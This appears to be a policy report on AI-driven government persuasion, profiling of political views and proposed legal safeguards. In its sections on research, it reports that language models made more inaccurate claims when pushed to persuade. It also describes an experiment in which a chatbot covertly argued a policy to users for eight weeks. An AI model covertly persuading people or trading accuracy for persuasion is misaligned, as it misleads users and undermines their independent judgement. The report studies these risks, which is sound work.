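How much limits on profiling would weaken government campaigns depends on how much more persuasive AI is with information about its audience than without it. If the difference is small, a ministry could comply with a strict privacy law and its campaigns would lose almost no persuasive power.

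### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position the models argued for.

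The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to show the model a participant's first rating and written reasons. The other two also used nine personal details, such as age, education and political party, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

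Other changes added much more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o instead of showing its 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Choosing each reply with software trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
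| Personalisation | 0.43 |

These figures come from different sets of models, so they cannot simply be added together. But a ministry could make most of these changes without holding a file on anyone.

Conversation is a less clear case because a chatbot responds to what people write, so even a model given no details about a participant receives information about her views as she talks. If a ministry ran such a chatbot and stored the conversations with phone numbers, it would hold personal data, probably including political opinions. Data protection law is therefore more relevant to a ministry's chatbot than to its posters.

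Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across all the conversations, fact-checking software rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, the models shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A ministry might therefore lose little persuasive power by checking its facts, but if it asked a model for the strongest possible case without checking the answer, it could mislead many people without meaning to.

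### Do personal details help?

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people debate subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They measured participants' opinions immediately before and after the debate.

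When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it was debating, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no such details. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers now say that their comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal details cannot establish whether personalisation helps. The original article reported the gap between 81% and 22% as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. GPT-4 with details raised the odds by 49% compared with GPT-4 without them, but the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise.

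The two studies therefore conflict less than they once seemed to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 participants in each GPT-4 group, too few to distinguish a large benefit from a very small one. Their design may also have favoured personalisation. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts and may have made the choice of argument more important. Participants had to defend an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details.

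A government is more likely to send people a message than to debate with them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, compared GPT-4 messages tailored to readers' personal attributes with untargeted ones. Both kinds were persuasive, and tailoring gave no advantage, even when the model used more attributes. This may be because the same argument for a policy works best on almost everyone, and GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe.

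In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) warned against concluding that personalisation cannot work, because they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

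The value of targeting may depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues. In that experiment, randomly chosen messages were enough to shift opinions on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but opinions on an immigration policy clearly shifted only when the researchers targeted the messages. The 0.43-point average across 707 issues could therefore hide a few on which personal data matters much more.

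### Experiments around real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its case to their stated preferences.

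People who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent figure for Trump was 2.2 points. The effects for the two leading candidates were larger in Canada (8.4 and 9.8 points) and Poland (9.5 and 6.3 points).

Each figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates how much one campaign would gain from using a chatbot. In Canada, for example, stated support for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points during a conversation with the chatbot that favoured him. The figures also measure voting intentions rather than actual votes, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

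In Canada, the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence. This cut the gain for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5.

Removing personalisation made less difference. One version of the Polish chatbot did not personalise its arguments, and its effect on vote choice was not significantly different from that of the personalised version. Personalisation did seem to increase turnout among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters. The personalised chatbot for Trzaskowski raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and the effect was 5.2 points weaker without personalisation. That is one positive result among many comparisons, and the personalised chatbot for his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, did not significantly raise turnout among Nawrocki's supporters.

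### A hypothetical message to ten million people

Suppose a ministry sends a message to ten million people and changes the minds of 2 in every 100, or 200,000 people. If tailoring the message to each recipient raises that to 2.5 in every 100, a ban on profiling might prevent the additional 50,000 changes of mind.

- The generic message persuades 10,000,000 × 0.02 = 200,000 people.
- The tailored message persuades 10,000,000 × 0.025 = 250,000 people.
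- A ban on profiling removes the difference, 50,000 people, and leaves the other 200,000.

The ban would therefore remove a fifth of the campaign's effect. This could still decide a close referendum, because 50,000 people who switch sides change the margin by 100,000 votes.

Half a person per 100 is a generous assumption. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points to an average effect of 9.4, or about a twentieth. At that ratio, tailoring would add only about 9,000 people to the ministry's 200,000.

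But the calculation assumes that the ministry can reach everybody. In practice it pays for advertisements and has to choose who sees them, and the same experiments suggest that personal data is much more useful for making that choice than for personalising messages. Participants who initially disagreed with the statement moved 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Talking only to people who disagreed would therefore have raised the average effect by almost six points, more than ten times what personalisation added.

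This is partly because people who already agree can't be persuaded much further. A ministry with a limited budget would still want to avoid paying to reach them. A label such as "might come round" is meant to help it do so, and applying that label to individuals requires information about their political opinions. A ban on profiling might weaken a campaign more by making persuadable people harder to find than by making its messages generic.

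### Experts, petitions and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, helps to explain why generic AI messages work. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies with an AI model or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

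The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters then studied the AI in two four-hour sessions, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restriction. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The AI apparently won by giving people more information, or what looked like information, which a model can do without personal data about them. It could do less of this in a short video or a one-line advertisement.

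Advertisements are a useful comparison for AI persuasion because governments already buy them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two survey experiments in which seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

Governments often want people to do something, such as get vaccinated or save energy, not just agree with a policy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI's effect on behaviour with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that conversations with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on behaviour, so personalisation could change behaviour substantially even if it barely changes opinions.

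### AI labels and named senders

Labeling AI-written messages might make them less persuasive, without any restriction on personal data, if readers trusted machines less than people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author.

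The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately after reading. The AI label made a difference of only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 2.0. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the small difference was not because people ignored it. However, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

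People learned from the label who had written the message, but for these policies the label did not make the message less persuasive. The policies were obscure, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so a label might matter more on a contested subject or next to a doubtful claim. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made the label sound like a recommendation.

Gallegos and colleagues named an AI model or a human expert as the author, not a ministry, and people may react differently when the sender has an obvious interest in the policy. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides indirect evidence. Its experiment used ChatGPT to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and ChatGPT persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. Naming an unpopular government might therefore weaken a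 message more than naming AI would, while naming a trusted health service might strengthen it. The failure of Fidesz's campaign is consistent with an unpopular government's name weakening a message, but cannot confirm it.

### Guessing political views from posts

A ministry that wants to choose its audience must first work out what people think. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to guess from online posts whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats. The posts came from 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their activity in partisan forums.

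Lee and colleagues measured success with a score on which random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect classification gets 1. From a single piece of text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person, using only posts on non-political subjects, it scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. Posts about religion were much more revealing than posts about sport or fashion.

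A person who never posts about politics may still reveal her party through what she writes about religion or health. Two language models inferred party from people's posts better than chance. Neither needed special training for the task, so a communications office could attempt it with ordinary software. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, is small and free to download, so a ministry could run a model like it on its own computers without sending the posts to a technology company.

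The Reddit results probably overstate how well this would work on the general public, because the researchers chose users who were popular in partisan forums. Guessing which of two parties someone supports is also easier than predicting who might change their mind about a pension reform. With a score of 0.80, many people would still be labeled wrongly, though even a wrong guess can count as sensitive data under EU law.

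Profiling can do harm even if it adds little to persuasion, because people who know the state is reading what they write may say less. The law scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, though this is evidence about what people read rather than what they say.

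The communication scholar Elizabeth Stoycheff tested the effect on speech more directly in an experiment published the same year. She reminded some participants of government surveillance, then asked whether they would discuss American air strikes on Facebook. Among those who considered the surveillance justified, the reminder made people who thought they held a minority opinion less willing to express it. Neither study involved AI, but the concern applies to any monitoring that people know about, including ICE's.

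### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Most of these experiments paid volunteers to read a message or hold a conversation, neither of which a ministry can make people do. To measure how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks.

After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

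The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, the covert persuasion would have changed support by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by an estimated 21 points.

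The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to bring up the policy. The chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users who were likely to see more mentions did not change their minds more. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a long argument, but arguing harder would have made the campaign easier to notice. Even this restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

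The experiment is an imperfect guide to government campaigns, because a ministry would usually buy advertisements or publish posts rather than secretly control a popular chatbot. Velez and colleagues also paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. But they limited how forcefully the chatbot could argue and studied only one policy, so a more determined campaign might have had a larger effect. They warn that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

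Few researchers question participants again later, so it is less certain how long the effects last. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI or to canvassers about giving to charity received a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI were no more generous than the others.

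A one-off campaign would therefore influence a vote more if it ran shortly beforehand than if it ran a year earlier. A government can also repeat its message for years, as Hungary's did with the vaccine mailing list. An experiment with a single conversation cannot show whether repetition would sustain the effect or make people stop reading.

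## Safeguards proposed for governments' use of persuasive AI

Judging by the experiments, a ban on profiling would make it harder for a government to find persuadable people, but its messages would stay almost as persuasive. Some reformers therefore want to extend data protection law to more public bodies, while others want to regulate official campaigns whether or not they use personal data.

### Applying the ordinary statute to public bodies

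The simplest reform is to delete the clauses that exempt governments from data protection law. Abu Bakar Munir, a law professor, has asked why Malaysia's act should not apply to the government, and an opposition member raised the same question in Singapore's parliament in 2019. Ministries would then have to answer citizens' requests for their data, and the regulator could investigate them. The United States has no general data protection statute to amend, so Congress would have to write one.

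Singapore's government objects that agencies must share records to serve people well. A statute can allow this, as European law does by letting ministries use data for public tasks under a regulator's supervision.

More seriously, deletion alone might achieve little. Malaysia's act would still cover only commercial transactions, and any other written law would still override Singapore's, including the one that gave police access to TraceTogether data. The British cases also show that a ministry can comply with a general statute and still target people who do not know why they are seeing a message.

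### Convention 108+ and narrower exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written detailed rules on how far exemptions may go. It opened Convention 108, a treaty on data protection, for signature in 1981. A 2018 protocol amends it, and lawyers call the amended version Convention 108+.

The old convention let a state declare that it would not apply the treaty to a whole category of files, such as those on national security. Convention 108+ ends this option. A state must instead justify each exception under Article 11, and the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the general principles of Article 11* (2025) recommend a test in three steps:

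1. The exception must serve a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the prosecution of crime.
2. It must be necessary for that aim. A mere advantage is not enough, and neither is an exception that a less intrusive measure could replace.
3. It must be proportionate, so lawmakers have to weigh the public benefit against the harm to people's privacy.

The exception must also be based on a public law detailed enough for people to foresee its effects. A state may delay someone's access to her data, but it may not deny her rights completely and permanently.

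If parliament passed an exception letting the labour ministry hide from people that it had classed them as opponents of its pension reform, the exception would fail at the second step. Informing the public about pensions is a legitimate aim, but the ministry can do that without secret files.

Whatever exception applies, a public body must still have a legal basis, keep data secure, add safeguards for sensitive data and face sanctions for violations. The Indian government's power to exempt an agency from the country's entire data protection act could not meet this standard, nor could the blanket exemptions in Singapore and Malaysia. Article 11 would therefore narrow exemptions for public bodies, exemptions made by notice and security exemptions.

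Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, allows states to make exceptions for security. Wetzling and Dietrich (2021), in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, a study invited by the Council of Europe, called some of the exceptions "remarkably broad" and wanted them narrowed. For national security and defence, a state may remove the data protection authority's powers to investigate and impose sanctions. It must then provide another form of "independent and effective review", but the treaty leaves the design to national law. The 2025 guidelines partly address the criticism by interpreting the general conditions for exceptions strictly, though they create no new obligations.

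Convention 108+ is also not yet in force, because it needs 38 ratifications. Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 33, and Moldova added another on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Hungary has ratified the protocol, while the United Kingdom has only signed it. India, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States have done neither. States outside Europe can join, as Argentina and Uruguay have, but most of the governments that have joined so far are already bound by their own laws.

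### Approval before an agency monitors opinions

Another safeguard would require an agency to get approval from a judge or an independent commissioner before monitoring people's opinions. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorisation for the bulk interception of communications. That ruling was about messages passing through cables, and extending it to public posts would be a considerable step. The safeguard would help most where the law gives public posts little protection, as in India and the United States.

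The application would have to state the purpose, the search terms, what information the agency would keep about individuals and when it would delete that information. A judge who read ICE's work statement alongside its privacy assessment would have had reason to ask whether ICE was looking for threats or for criticism.

Officials reasonably object that anybody may read public posts. A press officer cannot go to court each time she opens X, and police watching a riot spread cannot wait a week for permission. The approval requirement could apply only to systematic monitoring that records names or rates individuals. An agency could start urgent work immediately if it sought approval within a few days.

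Preventing approval from becoming a formality is harder. The judge hears only from the agency, not from the people whose posts it wants to read. Agencies also tend to ask for broad permissions that they can reuse, such as Britain's category approvals for intelligence agencies' data collections.

### A ban on inferring political views

A ban on profiling people using sensitive data would be stricter than requiring a judge's permission. The EU already forbids such profiling in political advertising. A general ban would also cover a ministry that labelled its critics in a database but never sent them an advertisement.

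*Stop the Chill*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on 27 October 2026, proposes that the US Congress prohibit any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyse sentiment across the online speech of whole populations. The ban would reach well beyond federal agencies because the federal government helps to fund many local police forces.

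Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI analysis of people's posts to a dragnet. Detectives have long used suspects' posts as evidence, but they had to start with a suspect and could read only so much. Software can scan everyone and flag people for their views rather than their actions. The group also points out that this can affect people on both the left and the right. In March 2021 the US Postal Service used AI-enabled tools to follow discussion of protests against lockdowns and 5G on Parler and Telegram, where many of the accounts leaned right.

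The proposal has two weaknesses as drafted. It covers only law enforcement, so a labour department could go on rating the public's posts. An agency might also claim that it was not analysing a whole population if it searched only for posts on one subject, as ICE's contractors did when they looked for posts about ICE. Congress would have to define what counts as analysing a whole population, and could perhaps ban any search that doesn't begin with a specific threat or suspect.

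Police could also complain that they would lose a cheap way to learn what residents think of them, even if they kept no names. They could run a survey instead, which would be slower, but respondents would know the police were asking.

A wider ban on inferring political views would be difficult to define. The labour ministry could avoid the words "political opinion" and select people who follow trade unions and read about early retirement. Tower Hamlets used a similar combination of interests to reach Muslims without selecting anybody by religion. The ban would therefore have to cover any category that reveals political views, whatever the advertiser calls it. The European Data Protection Supervisor took a similar approach when it treated the Commission's keywords as sensitive data. The ban would also have to cover inferences from posts that aren't about politics, because Lee and colleagues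 found that models can guess people's party from them.

Two bills before Congress, the JAWBONE Act and the Preventing AI Censorship Act, would help Americans challenge federal officials who try to restrict their speech, according to the R Street Institute's *Common Ground on Censorship*. They could help when officials press a platform to remove posts, but not when an agency quietly reads the posts. According to Techdirt, a third bill, the Right to Record Act of 2026, would let people sue federal officers who threaten, harass or surveil them for filming law enforcement. It would not help the Ohio teacher who called immigration officers thugs, because she had not filmed anyone.

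### How Brazil's Supreme Court stepped in

Brazil shows that a court can forbid the profiling of opinions without a ban in any statute. In 2020 journalists revealed that the justice ministry had compiled a file on 579 police and other security officials whom it identified as "antifascist", and on three academics. A political party, Rede Sustentabilidade, challenged the ministry in the Supreme Court in a case called ADPF 722. (An ADPF is a claim that the state has violated a fundamental rule of the Constitution.)

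Brazil's general data protection law was little help because it leaves public security to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed. It also took effect only in September 2020, a month after the court first ruled.

The judges relied on the Constitution instead, including its protection of privacy and free expression. By nine votes to one, they suspended any act by the ministry to produce or share information about the private lives and political choices of public servants, academics and other citizens who were lawfully expressing their views. The court confirmed the order in a final judgment in May 2022. It held that recording citizens' political leanings was a misuse of intelligence work, though it did not object to intelligence work as such.

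ADPF 765 was closer to sentiment monitoring, because it concerned communications staff. The Green Party had complained that offices of the presidency were producing reports on what legislators and journalists posted on social media, and the court held that this was unconstitutional too. Under that ruling, a Brazilian labour ministry could not safely keep reports on named journalists who criticised its pension reform, even if all their posts were public.

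The rulings' practical effects are less clear. The justice minister had removed the ministry's head of intelligence before the first ruling, so the scandal had consequences even without the court. Federal police later alleged that Abin, the civilian intelligence agency, had unlawfully tracked the phones of politicians, journalists and others between 2019 and 2021. ADPF 722 was directed at the justice ministry and evidently did not end political surveillance elsewhere in the state. Neither judgment appointed anyone to inspect the offices concerned, so outsiders would probably need another leak to discover a new file.

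### Can government targeting be democratic?

The proposals so far mostly concern what a government may learn about people. Andrić and Kasirzadeh examine the campaigns themselves, which they do not want to ban. They accept that targeting can direct help to the people who need it and save public money, but argue that British practice conflicts with democracy because citizens cannot judge campaigns they never see and lose control over their information when agencies combine official records with commercial data. They also warn that people who feel watched may censor themselves, and that software that learns from biased records may single out groups that already suffer discrimination.

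One proposal adapts five requirements for public-interest AI from the researchers Züger and Asghari. The government would have to justify a campaign publicly, make sure it did not harm equality, involve the people it meant to reach, protect their data and let outsiders check the system. An independent body of experts would supervise all this.

Public health is a good test because few people object to its aims. Andrić and Kasirzadeh note that governments have long used leaflets and television to warn smokers. Smokers know why these warnings are meant for them, but people who receive a targeted advertisement may not know what the state has inferred about them.

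If measles broke out in a city, the health ministry might want to reach parents of unvaccinated children. It could easily justify the campaign, and a few days of talking to parents might improve the message. But the framework also calls for informed consent from everyone whose data the ministry uses, and the parents who most distrust vaccines would be the least likely to give it. This consent rule is too strict. The framework presents consent as a general requirement of British data protection law, but a public task can also provide a legal basis. The framework works better for an outbreak if the ministry openly explains how it chose its audience and the independent body reviews the campaign soon after it starts.

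The framework fits some crime prevention well. For a 2021 campaign called Breaking the Cycle of Fear, Police Scotland arranged interviews with people who had escaped violence, used their accounts to make a short film, and asked them whether it was realistic. Almost 500 people in the target audience sought help from Scotland's Violence Reduction Unit within three months. That is a better result than the anger over the chicken-shop campaign against knife crime, but it does not prove that the film caused people to seek help or that consulting the interviewees made it more effective.

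The British campaign against denial-of-service attacks could also have been more open and still worked. Its advertisements already told teenagers that the police were watching for these crimes, so publishing the search terms would have revealed little.

Other campaigns would fail if the government disclosed its role. In 2015, a media company launched SuperSisters, an online platform for young British Muslim women. It presented itself as a place for empowering content, but a counter-extremism arm of the government secretly funded it, and its content was meant to counter views that the state considered too Islamic. The project depended on its audience not knowing this. A defender could say that extremists recruit covertly and that an official logo would drive away the people most at risk.

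That argument needs evidence that such campaigns work. Andrić and Kasirzadeh cite a Foreign Office employee who said that officials often target people at risk of extremism to show that they are doing something, despite evidence that the campaigns have no effect or make matters worse. Andrić and Kasirzadeh leave open whether governments should use targeting for national security when they cannot be transparent about it.

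### A public register of government advertisements

A register is the easiest part of this framework to put into practice. Andrić and Kasirzadeh want the government to disclose every targeted campaign, including its content, audience, reasons for targeting and some measure of its success. The labour ministry would have to publish all versions of its pension message side by side, so a journalist could see that it had made different promises to manual workers and office staff.

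A register would cover messages that use no personal data, which data protection law does not reach. It would also help enforcement, since people could complain about advertisements they had never been shown. The Commission's campaign, for example, was discovered through the advertisement library that EU law requires X to keep.

The entries would need more detail than a list of chosen categories:

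- They would have to include exclusions, because the Commission used its keywords to leave people out.
- They should show who actually saw the advertisement. Platforms' software makes part of that choice, and some of the Home Office's warnings to migrants in France and Belgium appeared in Mexico.
- They should cover contractors, smart speakers and direct messages. Otherwise, neither SuperSisters nor the candle campaign would appear.

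Police would object that a register could warn criminals, and a health service might worry that it would embarrass a small group, such as people at risk of a sexually transmitted infection in one town. The government could delay publication in such cases, as long as an outside body immediately received the full entry and decided when the delay should end.

A register would make a misleading message public but would not stop anyone from sending it. The White House's reply to criticism of its altered photograph suggests that some governments would accept that publicity.

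### Keeping public-service data out of campaigns

Hungary's political use of vaccine registrations is the best argument for separating public services from political communication. Under such a rule, offices could use contact details collected for a service only to run that service, and could not pass them to a party or to ministers' publicity staff. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle already has much the same effect, but a specific rule would be harder to evade with a vague consent form and would bind governments that are exempt from ordinary data protection law.

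Singapore's TraceTogether law is a useful model, though parliament wrote it mainly to restrict the police. It permits only a short list of uses for the data, overrides other laws and requires the data to be deleted.

A government will reply that it has to write to people. If the pension age rises, for example, the labour ministry should tell 64-year-olds, and the news may make ministers look good or bad. The rule could therefore allow only letters with information that recipients need to use a service or comply with a law. That would permit a letter giving a woman her new retirement date, but not one telling her how well the prime minister has protected pensioners, or Narendra Modi's letter about his government's programmes.

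A rule separating government-held data from persuasion must be enforceable before votes are cast. An election commission could enforce it, as Human Rights Watch recommended for Hungary, but would need that power all year, unlike India's election code, which applies only around elections. The rule would not stop a ministry from paying a platform to target its messages, as British public bodies do.

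### Labels for AI-made content and the AI convention

A duty to disclose AI-made content would cover some messages that use no personal data. The EU's AI Act already contains one for deepfakes. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (2024), a wider treaty that is open for signature, requires states to have transparency rules, including rules on identifying AI-generated content. Where appropriate, people must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system and not a person.

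AI labels may not make messages less persuasive. The label tested by Gallegos and colleagues had almost no effect, which is a reason not to rely on labels as a defence against propaganda. But people may still want to know whether a photograph is real. If officials use tools like Britain's Assist for most of their writing, a universal labelling rule would soon put the label on everything, and readers would learn nothing from it. It would be more useful to label realistic images, sound and video, and chatbots that speak for a ministry.

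The convention's other duties are more relevant to persuasion. States must seek to protect people's ability to "freely form opinions", provide a way to complain about AI systems that violate human rights, and assess whether to ban certain uses. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies working for them, so they would cover the labour ministry's contractor. But the treaty mostly requires states to "adopt or maintain measures" of their choice. SecurityWeek reported that Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), questioned whether the treaty's principles and obligations could be enforced because they were "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

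She also criticised the exclusion for security. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the convention does not cover national defence. While governments were still negotiating the text, ECNL (2023) argued that human rights treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security, by law and only where necessary and proportionate, but do not exclude the whole field from their scope.

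If an intelligence service used AI to read citizens' posts about the pension reform, the convention's duties on risk assessment, remedies and reporting would not apply. The convention still requires excluded activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, so a government could argue that they remain bound by law. The exclusion's wording, "related to", is also looser than "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act. On this point the Council of Europe's newer treaty is weaker than Convention 108+, which no longer lets states exclude security. Privacy International sees a similar pattern in Britain, where intelligence agencies remain exempt from many rules even when the government regulates AI.

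The convention is not in force either. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signatures by 20 states and the EU but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The United Kingdom and the United States have signed, but India, Singapore and Malaysia have not.

### Audit by a body outside the executive

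Every safeguard described so far depends on someone who can check what officials do. Andrić and Kasirzadeh propose an independent body of experts from several disciplines that would oversee a campaign from its design onward and train the officials who run it. They have reason to think officials need this help, since one insider described a British counter-radicalisation campaign's approach as "throwing things at a wall to see what sticks".

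An auditor that also trains ministries has a conflict of interest, however. If it had advised the labour ministry on its pension campaign, it would later have to judge its own advice. A separate unit could do the training, leaving the auditor free to criticise.

An auditor that is independent in law may still fail to confront the government, as Hungary's data protection authority did. Parliament might reduce this risk through the way it appoints and pays the auditor, for example by requiring the opposition to agree to the choice. But no appointment rule can guarantee that the auditor will stand up to the government, and a party with a large enough majority can rewrite the rule. Publishing the findings would at least let voters and courts see what the auditor found and whether it acted.

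An auditor should also be able to inspect without waiting for a complaint, which India's Data Protection Board cannot do, and to make binding decisions, which the American GAO cannot do. It would need access to contractors' and platforms' records, and the power to suspend a campaign while it investigated. Otherwise its ruling could come long after the advertisements had ended, as happened in the Commission's case.

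### Which safeguards would have changed the six cases?

To compare the proposals, it helps to fix one outcome in each case:

- **Singapore and Malaysia:** the police could obtain TraceTogether data despite a minister's promise. Malaysia has no comparable documented case to test.
- **India:** the government never explained where it got the phone numbers for Modi's letter.
- **United States:** ICE's contractors compiled dossiers on online critics.
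- **United Kingdom:** candle buyers apparently heard fire-safety messages without learning why.
- **European Commission:** advertisements on X left people out because of words associated with their politics.
- **Hungary:** people who had registered for a vaccine received political emails.

The answers are judgements about what would probably have happened. "In place" means a version of the safeguard already existed. In the Commission's case, for example, the law already restricted the use of political opinions, and the register and the outside regulator exposed the breach but did not prevent it.

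Disclosing that AI made the content would have changed none of these outcomes, because none of them depended on hiding it. Disclosure would have been relevant to the White House's photograph and the Hungarian war video. Outside audit would help in more cases than any other safeguard, provided the auditor has the powers described above and the will to use them.

| Safeguard | Singapore and Malaysia | India | United States | United Kingdom | European Commission | Hungary |
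|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute binds public bodies | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | In place | In place | In place |
| Exemptions only where necessary and proportionate | Perhaps | No | Probably | No | No | No |
| Independent approval before monitoring opinions | No | No | Probably | No | Perhaps | No |
| Ban on inferring political views | No | No | Perhaps | No | In place | No |
| Public register of advertisements and audiences | No | Perhaps | No | Probably | In place | No |
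| Disclosure of AI-made content | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wall between public-service data and campaigning | No | Perhaps | No | No | No | Probably |
| Audit by a body outside the executive | Perhaps | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | In place | Probably |
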